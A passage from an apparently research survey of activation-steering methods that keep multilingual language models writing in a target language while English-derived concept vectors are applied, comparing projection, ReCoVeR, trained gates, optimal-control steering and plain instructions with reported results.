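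The meaning vectors were largely independent of the language pair. When Lasnier and colleagues combined meaning vectors from one pair of languages with language vectors from another, the translations were about as good as with a matching pair, except for low-resource languages such as Wolof. The top meaning head's vectors for different language pairs generally had cosine similarities of 0.7 to 0.9, while the top language head's vectors were similar only if the target languages were the same or related. Converting the language vector for French into words gave "French", "Quebec" and "à", while converting the meaning vectors gave tokens from many scripts.

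The heads are less useful for finding English. With 1% of the language heads disabled, the model could not write consistently in target languages other than English and mixed several languages in one sentence. It still wrote English when that was the target. The model seems to need the language heads mainly to override its English default, so leaving them out of a concept vector might not remove the English that comes from elsewhere.

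The method has further limits when applied to concept vectors. The small networks also contribute to v and may already have mixed language and concept. Some heads serve both roles, so cutting them would weaken the concept. "Meaning" here also refers only to the task of reproducing a sentence's content, not to a concept such as joy. The result is consistent with *Causality ≠ Invariance* (2026), which extracted vectors for the task of giving a word's opposite. Vectors from English prompts also steered Spanish prompts, and the paper concludes that the vectors strengthen the task while the prompt determines the language. A task like this may be easier to separate from language than a style is.

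### Data and tests compared

The methods differ most in the data they need beyond the English contrast pairs.

| Method | Additional data | Tests on concept vectors | Other tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Projection | a few hundred sentences per language, without concept labels | none for language | activations during reasoning |
| Averaging | contrast pairs for the concept in several languages | sentiment and figurative language | none needed |
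| Autoencoder features | an autoencoder for the model, and about 100 sentences or more per language | related filters only | control of the output language |
| Attention heads | parallel sentences and many runs of translation prompts | none for English-derived vectors | translation |

Projection is the easiest method to try, because the same language vectors work for every concept. It is also easy to check by steering with v and v' at the same strengths, running language identification on the output and measuring the concept separately. Projecting a random direction of the same kind out of v would show whether any improvement comes from removing language.

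Averaging has the best evidence but needs the most labelled data. Someone who already has good contrast pairs in the target language can use a native vector, and the figurative results give little reason to expect an average to work much better. Averaging is more useful when the target language has no such pairs. For example, a vector for Javanese could come from German, Chinese and Arabic pairs, without any Javanese or English data.

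## Keeping the output language while steering

The methods in the previous section all change the steering vector. Another option is to leave the English-derived vector as it is and add a second intervention that keeps the text in the target language.

In the invented joy example, the vector (2, 0.5, 1) at a strength of 4 moved a French activation from (2, −2, 0) to (10, 0, 4), on the border with English. Adding the French direction, (0, −1, 0), at a strength of 2 moves it on to (10, −2, 4), and the text stays French. In general, suppose v is the steering vector, α its strength, and ℓ a language vector of length 1 that points toward the target language. The language vector cancels the push toward English if its strength is

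β = −α (v · ℓ)

If both vectors act at the same layer, the result is the same as projecting ℓ out of v. The second intervention is more flexible, though, because it can act at other layers, and making it stronger than β also counters the model's own tendency to fall back on English. Like projection, it leaves the English-only wording in place, so the third entry of the activation is still 4.

Schut and colleagues used this arrangement, pairing every topic vector with a language vector. Kang and colleagues also used it, adding separately extracted vectors, each at its own layer.

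### Language vectors at every layer

Sterz and colleagues designed ReCoVeR for models that answer in the wrong language. It uses the language vectors described in the first section, with a separate vector r for every language and layer. At each layer, the method scales the vector to length 1, multiplies it by the steering strength and adds it to the activation of every token except the first. It then rescales each activation to the length it had before steering.

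When the question and the answer should be in the same language, the method adds that language's vector. When they differ, it adds a difference:

h' = h + α (r_target − r_source) / |r_target − r_source|

The formula has no fixed reference language, so it works for a French question with a German answer as well as for an English one.

Sterz and colleagues tested the method on prompts that name the answer language. The table gives the percentage of lines in the requested language and the percentage of correct answers, before and after steering.

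| Model | Right language, English prompts | Right language, prompts in several languages | Correct answers, prompts in several languages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 91.0 → 97.9 | 33.1 → 93.7 | 16.6 → 25.4 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 92.3 → 95.2 | 58.0 → 88.1 | 27.8 → 32.1 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 81.8 → 94.5 | 35.7 → 76.1 | 17.9 → 27.4 |

An answer counted as correct only if it was in the requested language, so part of the accuracy gain comes from the model using that language more often. In some languages, accuracy fell. When Swahili was requested, the share of Llama's lines in Swahili rose from 38.6% to 72.4%, but the share of correct answers fell from 22.2% to 13.1%. Basque showed the same pattern on a smaller scale.

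An older method, which computes its vectors to counter the model's preference for English, did not help Llama on the prompts in several languages. With this method, 33.4% of lines were in the right language, almost the same as without steering. Sterz and colleagues explain that a model given a non-English prompt tends to answer in the language of the prompt, so steering it away from English does not address the problem.

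When the prompt was already in the target language, the models usually answered in that language even without steering. Llama wrote 98.7% of its lines in the right language without steering and 99.1% with it. Gemma, which more often defaults to English, fell from 88.4% to 87.8%. A trained version of the method, which learns from 4,400 translated examples how to combine the language vectors with the activation, raised Gemma's share to 98.1%. On a separate question-answering test in the same setting, the untrained method lowered Llama's accuracy from 64.4% to 61.3%, while the older method lowered it to 52.8%.

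People who add an English-derived concept vector to French text usually work with prompts and answers in the same language. But Sterz and colleagues did not add a concept vector, so their results do not show how well ReCoVeR would keep the output in the right language when one is added.

Sterz and colleagues left one layer of Qwen out of the steering at a time, using complex questions in six languages. With steering at all layers, 90.5% of lines were in the right language. Leaving out layer 1 or 2 caused the largest losses, and leaving out one of the late layers, 22 to 27, also hurt more than leaving out a middle layer. The paper links this to the idea that the middle layers reason in a space centred on English. The result also suggests adding the concept vector in the middle layers, where concept vectors usually work best, and a language vector in the last layers, where it could correct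 the push toward English that the concept vector caused.

Restoring the activation's original length suits small changes but could undo strong concept steering. In the joy example, the steered activation (10, −2, 4) is almost four times as long as the original (2, −2, 0). Restoring the original length gives (2.6, −0.5, 1.0). The text is still French, but most of the added joy is gone and the activation is closer to the English border than it was originally. It would be safer to restore the length the activation had after the concept vector was added but before the language vector was added.

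### Strengths that depend on the activation

A constant strength pushes every token equally hard, even when the text is already firmly in the target language. Tuning the strength for each language helps: in *Strengthening Target-Language Features*, it raised the average gain on a cause-and-effect test from 4.8 to 11.3 percentage points. But it still treats all tokens alike. Gurgurov, Maurya and colleagues (2026), in *Compositional Activation Steering Across Languages and Behaviors with Contextual Gates*, instead use a gate, a formula that computes the strength from the activation itself. At every layer,

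α = w · h + b

h' = h + α d

Here d is the steering vector for that layer, scaled to length 1. Training keeps d and the model fixed and sets only w, which has one weight per activation dimension, and the single number b.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that d points toward French, w is −0.5 times d, and b is 2. A token at position 2 along d gets a strength of 2 − 1 = 1 and moves to 3. A token at −1, on the English side, gets a strength of 2 + 0.5 = 2.5 and moves to 1.5. With a constant strength of 1, the second token would have moved only to 0, the border between English and French.

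Gurgurov and colleagues train a gate on 60 prompts with completions that show the wanted attribute, adjusting w and b to make those completions more likely. A penalty keeps the strengths close to the best constant strength, because gates trained without it can end up barely intervening. In Llama 3.1 8B, removing the penalty lowered the average score for single attributes from 86.6 to 81.9. Training for one attribute takes about four minutes on one GPU.

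Gates trained one at a time can fail when they are used together. A language gate trained alone has only processed activations without a humour vector, and adding that vector changes the activations the gate uses to compute its strength. Gurgurov and colleagues therefore train the gates separately, then continue training them together with all the vectors active and one shared objective. Starting the joint training from random values instead lowered Llama 3.1 8B's score from 83.2 to 72.1.

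### Nine models, nine languages, 14 behaviours

Gurgurov and colleagues studied nine models with 2 to 14 billion parameters from the Llama, Qwen, Gemma, Mistral and Aya families. They steered step-by-step reasoning, formality, humour, truthfulness, refusal, bias and toxicity in both directions, which makes 14 behaviours. The behaviour vectors came entirely from English data. For each language vector, they contrasted one language with the eight others, so that the vector would not just separate English from everything else. They tested all 126 pairs of language and behaviour, mostly on questions in a mix of languages. As a baseline, they added an instruction such as "Respond in German, humorously" to the question.

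The score is the harmonic mean of the language, behaviour and relevance scores. For some safety behaviours, the behaviour score already covers relevance. The table gives the average over the nine models.

| Target language | Constant strength | Instruction | Separately trained gates | Jointly trained gates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 70.6 | 73.3 | 71.2 | 82.5 |
| Spanish | 60.2 | 75.7 | 66.6 | 85.3 |
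| German | 57.2 | 76.5 | 69.6 | 85.1 |
| Korean | 54.6 | 71.7 | 67.2 | 79.7 |
| Italian | 51.8 | 75.0 | 66.8 | 83.7 |
| Polish | 50.2 | 73.6 | 66.7 | 82.1 |
| Japanese | 42.3 | 63.4 | 51.2 | 80.4 |
| Russian | 32.7 | 73.2 | 66.0 | 83.5 |
| Arabic | 26.5 | 69.2 | 57.7 | 79.7 |
| Average | 49.6 | 72.4 | 64.8 | 82.5 |

At constant strength, English scores 10 points higher than the next-best language and 44 higher than Arabic. With jointly trained gates, all nine languages score within 6 points of each other, and English is average. Separately trained gates are less reliable. In Gemma 2 9B they scored 50.8, compared with 64.7 for constant strength and 82.5 for jointly trained gates.

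The jointly trained gates also preserved more of the models' knowledge. On four multiple-choice tests, Llama 3.1 8B and Llama 3.2 3B averaged 70.7% without steering, 63.9% with two jointly gated vectors and 41.6% with two vectors at constant strength. At constant strength, Llama 3.1 8B got 25.1% on a general knowledge test with four options per question, which is about chance. These figures come from only four pairs of language and behaviour.

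### What the gates reveal about English

The results show that behaviour vectors from English data are usable in eight other languages once the strength adapts to the activation. They do not show how much English the vectors contain, because the score mixes three things. Suppose an answer set scores 0.9 for language, 0.9 for behaviour and 0.3 for relevance. The harmonic mean is

3 / (1/0.9 + 1/0.9 + 1/0.3) = 0.54

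and it would also be 0.54 if language had the low score and relevance a high one. A low figure for Arabic could therefore mean drift to English, collapse or a lost behaviour.

The English lead at constant strength is consistent with an English component, but part of it exists before any behaviour vector is added. With language steering alone at constant strength, English scored 92.1, Russian 80.2 and Arabic 64.1. Adding a behaviour vector lowered the score by about 22 points for English, 19 for Korean, and between 30 and 48 for the other seven languages. An English component could explain why English lost less than those seven languages, but not why Korean lost less than English.

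Collapse is at least as good an explanation for the losses. Gurgurov and colleagues added both vectors at every layer, each at a strength tuned for that vector alone, so the combined change was much larger than either vector was tuned for. The guessing-level knowledge scores in Llama 3.1 8B are consistent with collapse. Models are probably also more robust to such a disturbance in English, the language they handle best.

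The success of the jointly trained gates is also hard to credit to the English-derived directions alone. In Llama 3.1 8B, the gates of two attributes had the same sign at 71% of the measured points (combinations of layer and token) before joint training, but at only 39% afterwards, so at most points one vector was added and the other subtracted. A behaviour vector that is sometimes subtracted no longer acts as a simple "more humour" direction, and the gates learned from examples of the desired answers. Gurgurov and colleagues also did not extract native behaviour vectors, which might have scored higher with the same gates.

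They already run language identification on every answer, so with little extra work they could report the language score on its own, with and without the behaviour vector. That would show more directly how much the English-derived vector shifts the text away from the target language.

### The smallest push that is enough

Another approach calculates the push instead of learning it. Michaelov, Amo Alonso and colleagues (2026), in *Target-Language Generation in Multilingual Models*, treat language control as a problem in optimal control, the mathematics of finding the best way to bring a system to a desired state. At each layer, they train a linear classifier to tell the source language from the target language, then find the smallest change θ to the activation that makes the classifier's score for the target language high enough.

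If the classifier's probability for the target language is 1 / (1 + e^(−w·h)), requiring a probability of at least p means that w · h must be at least t = ln(p / (1 − p)). The shortest change is

θ = ((t − w · h) / |w|²) w  if w · h < t

θ = 0  otherwise

Adding θ brings w · h to exactly t. No shorter change does this, because any movement perpendicular to w would add length without affecting the classifier. The formula has the same form as activation capping, which Faruna applied to a refusal vector, but it uses a language direction.

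In the joy example, suppose w = (0, −1, 0), which gives French activations positive values, and the required probability is 0.9, so t is about 2.2. The activation on the border, (10, 0, 4), moves to (10, −2.2, 4). A token's activation at (6, −3, 2) has a value of 3, which is already above t, so it doesn't move.

Michaelov and colleagues gave eight models the beginning of a story in English, Spanish, Hindi or Chinese and steered them, without any instruction, to write the last sentence in one of the other languages. They counted a sentence as successful if it was in the right language, was closer in meaning to a plausible ending than to an implausible one, and was about as fluent as unsteered text in that language. They measured fluency with a model based on counts of short word sequences, because a neural model can overrate the fluency of repetitive text.

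The method beat a difference-of-averages language vector in five of the eight models, matched it in Qwen 3 8B, and did worse in EuroLLM 9B and Gemma 3 1B. It needed less tuning, since one setting at all layers worked best for most models, while the language vector's best layer had to be found for each model. That setting required the classifier to put the probability of the source language below one in a hundred million, which raises t in the formula to about 18.4. The push was the smallest that met this threshold, which made it larger than the push needed to cross the classifier's boundary between languages.

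Steering into English worked in all the models, but in EuroLLM the only other pair that worked was English to Spanish. Michaelov and colleagues suggest that this is partly because the classifier has only two classes. A classifier that separates English from Hindi must also put Spanish, Chinese and everything else in one of those two classes, so steering out of the English class does not guarantee Hindi output. A classifier can also be accurate even if the model does not use the same boundary when it generates text.

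The method is attractive for keeping the output language during concept steering because it would act only on tokens that the concept vector pushes out of the target language. Nobody has tested this, however. The experiments included no concept vector, and the classifiers learned from ordinary sentences, so they might misjudge activations that a strong concept vector has moved far from ordinary text.

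### The plain instruction

The simplest way to keep the output language is to instruct the model to use it. In Gurgurov and colleagues' tests of language control without behaviour steering, the nine models averaged 94.7 with an instruction, 93.1 with gates and 82.5 with constant-strength language vectors. Qwen 2.5 14B scored 100 with the instruction in every language except English, where it scored 98.3.

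Llama 3.1 8B is the exception. It averaged about 72 with the instruction and 97 with gates. It scored only 20 when the instruction asked for English, because many of the questions were in other languages. Steering looks especially good in a model that follows language instructions badly. For example, steering's lead over instructions in *CLaS-Bench*, reported in the first section, also comes from this model.

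Even in Llama 3.1 8B, the result depends on the language. *CLaS-Bench* reports how often the model answered in the requested language, here with the better of two prompting baselines and with a difference-of-averages vector.

| Requested language | Prompting | Language vector |
|---|---|---|
| German | 55.7 | 97.4 |
| Arabic | 47.4 | 97.1 |
| Kazakh | 75.2 | 32.3 |
| Georgian | 91.9 | 21.3 |
| Tibetan | 64.6 | 4.5 |

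The language vector fails for languages the model has learned poorly, and an English-derived concept vector is also most likely to cause problems in those languages.

Instructions can also fail, because other text in the prompt can override them. *Output Language Confusion under Multilingual Prompt Contamination* (2026) put a single irrelevant foreign-language sentence before factual questions. With a Hindi sentence, 58% of Llama 3.1 8B's answers switched to Devanagari, the script of Hindi. Of 148 such answers to questions that the model had answered correctly without the sentence, 120 were still correct, so the sentence mostly affected language rather than knowledge. A concept vector with an English component could change the output language in a similar way, though the study did not test steering.

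An instruction and a language vector can work together, as in most of ReCoVeR's tests. Cegin and colleagues added language vectors while models generated example texts in 11 languages, then trained classifiers on these texts. The classifiers' average score was 1.7 to 3.2 points higher than with the prompt alone, depending on the model and layer. Cegin and colleagues chose the steering strength separately for each case, so the gains with one fixed strength might be smaller.

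### Which method suits which case

For most instruction-tuned models, the plain instruction is the sensible starting point. It needs no data or tuning, and it works in some languages where the language vector fails. Jointly trained gates have a 10-point lead over instructions, but much of it probably comes from behaviours that models resist when asked. For compliance with harmful requests, instructions scored 8.4 and gates 90.5, while for an informal tone, instructions scored 41.5 and gates 15.4.

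The comparison by Gurgurov and colleagues also leaves out the simplest mixture, which is to set the language with an instruction and the behaviour with an English-derived vector. They used either instructions for both or steering for both. The sentiment experiments of Laurent and colleagues come close to this mixture because they applied the English vector to sentences already in the target language. In Gemma 3, 96% of the Basque texts stayed in Basque, so a second intervention to control the language may sometimes be unnecessary.

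A language vector is the better choice when the model doesn't follow the instruction, as often happens with Llama 3.1 8B on non-English prompts, and can write the target language well. Extracting the vector requires only parallel sentences, which exist for 200 languages. Anyone using it with a concept vector should tune both strengths together, because strengths tuned separately can cause collapse when combined.

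Jointly trained gates make sense when the behaviours and languages are fixed and there are example answers to train on, but they are less suitable for an open-ended service. On questions in seven languages not used in training, the gates scored 0.68 on a scale from 0 to 1, and instructions scored 0.79. Recomputing the language vectors with the new languages raised the gates' score only to 0.69.

Optimal-control steering is worth using when nobody can tune the steering strength for each language, but only after checking that it works for the particular model and target language, because there were failures in EuroLLM and Gemma 3.

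If the target language has its own script, another option is to leave the activations alone and restrict which tokens the model can choose. *Language Confusion Gate* (2025) trains a small add-on that predicts which groups of languages are acceptable for the next token and blocks the others only when necessary. When a model slips into the wrong language, a token in the right language is usually still among the five most likely, so blocking the wrong one is often enough. This could keep a steered Thai answer from switching to English, but not a French one, because the add-on treats all languages in the Latin alphabet as one group.
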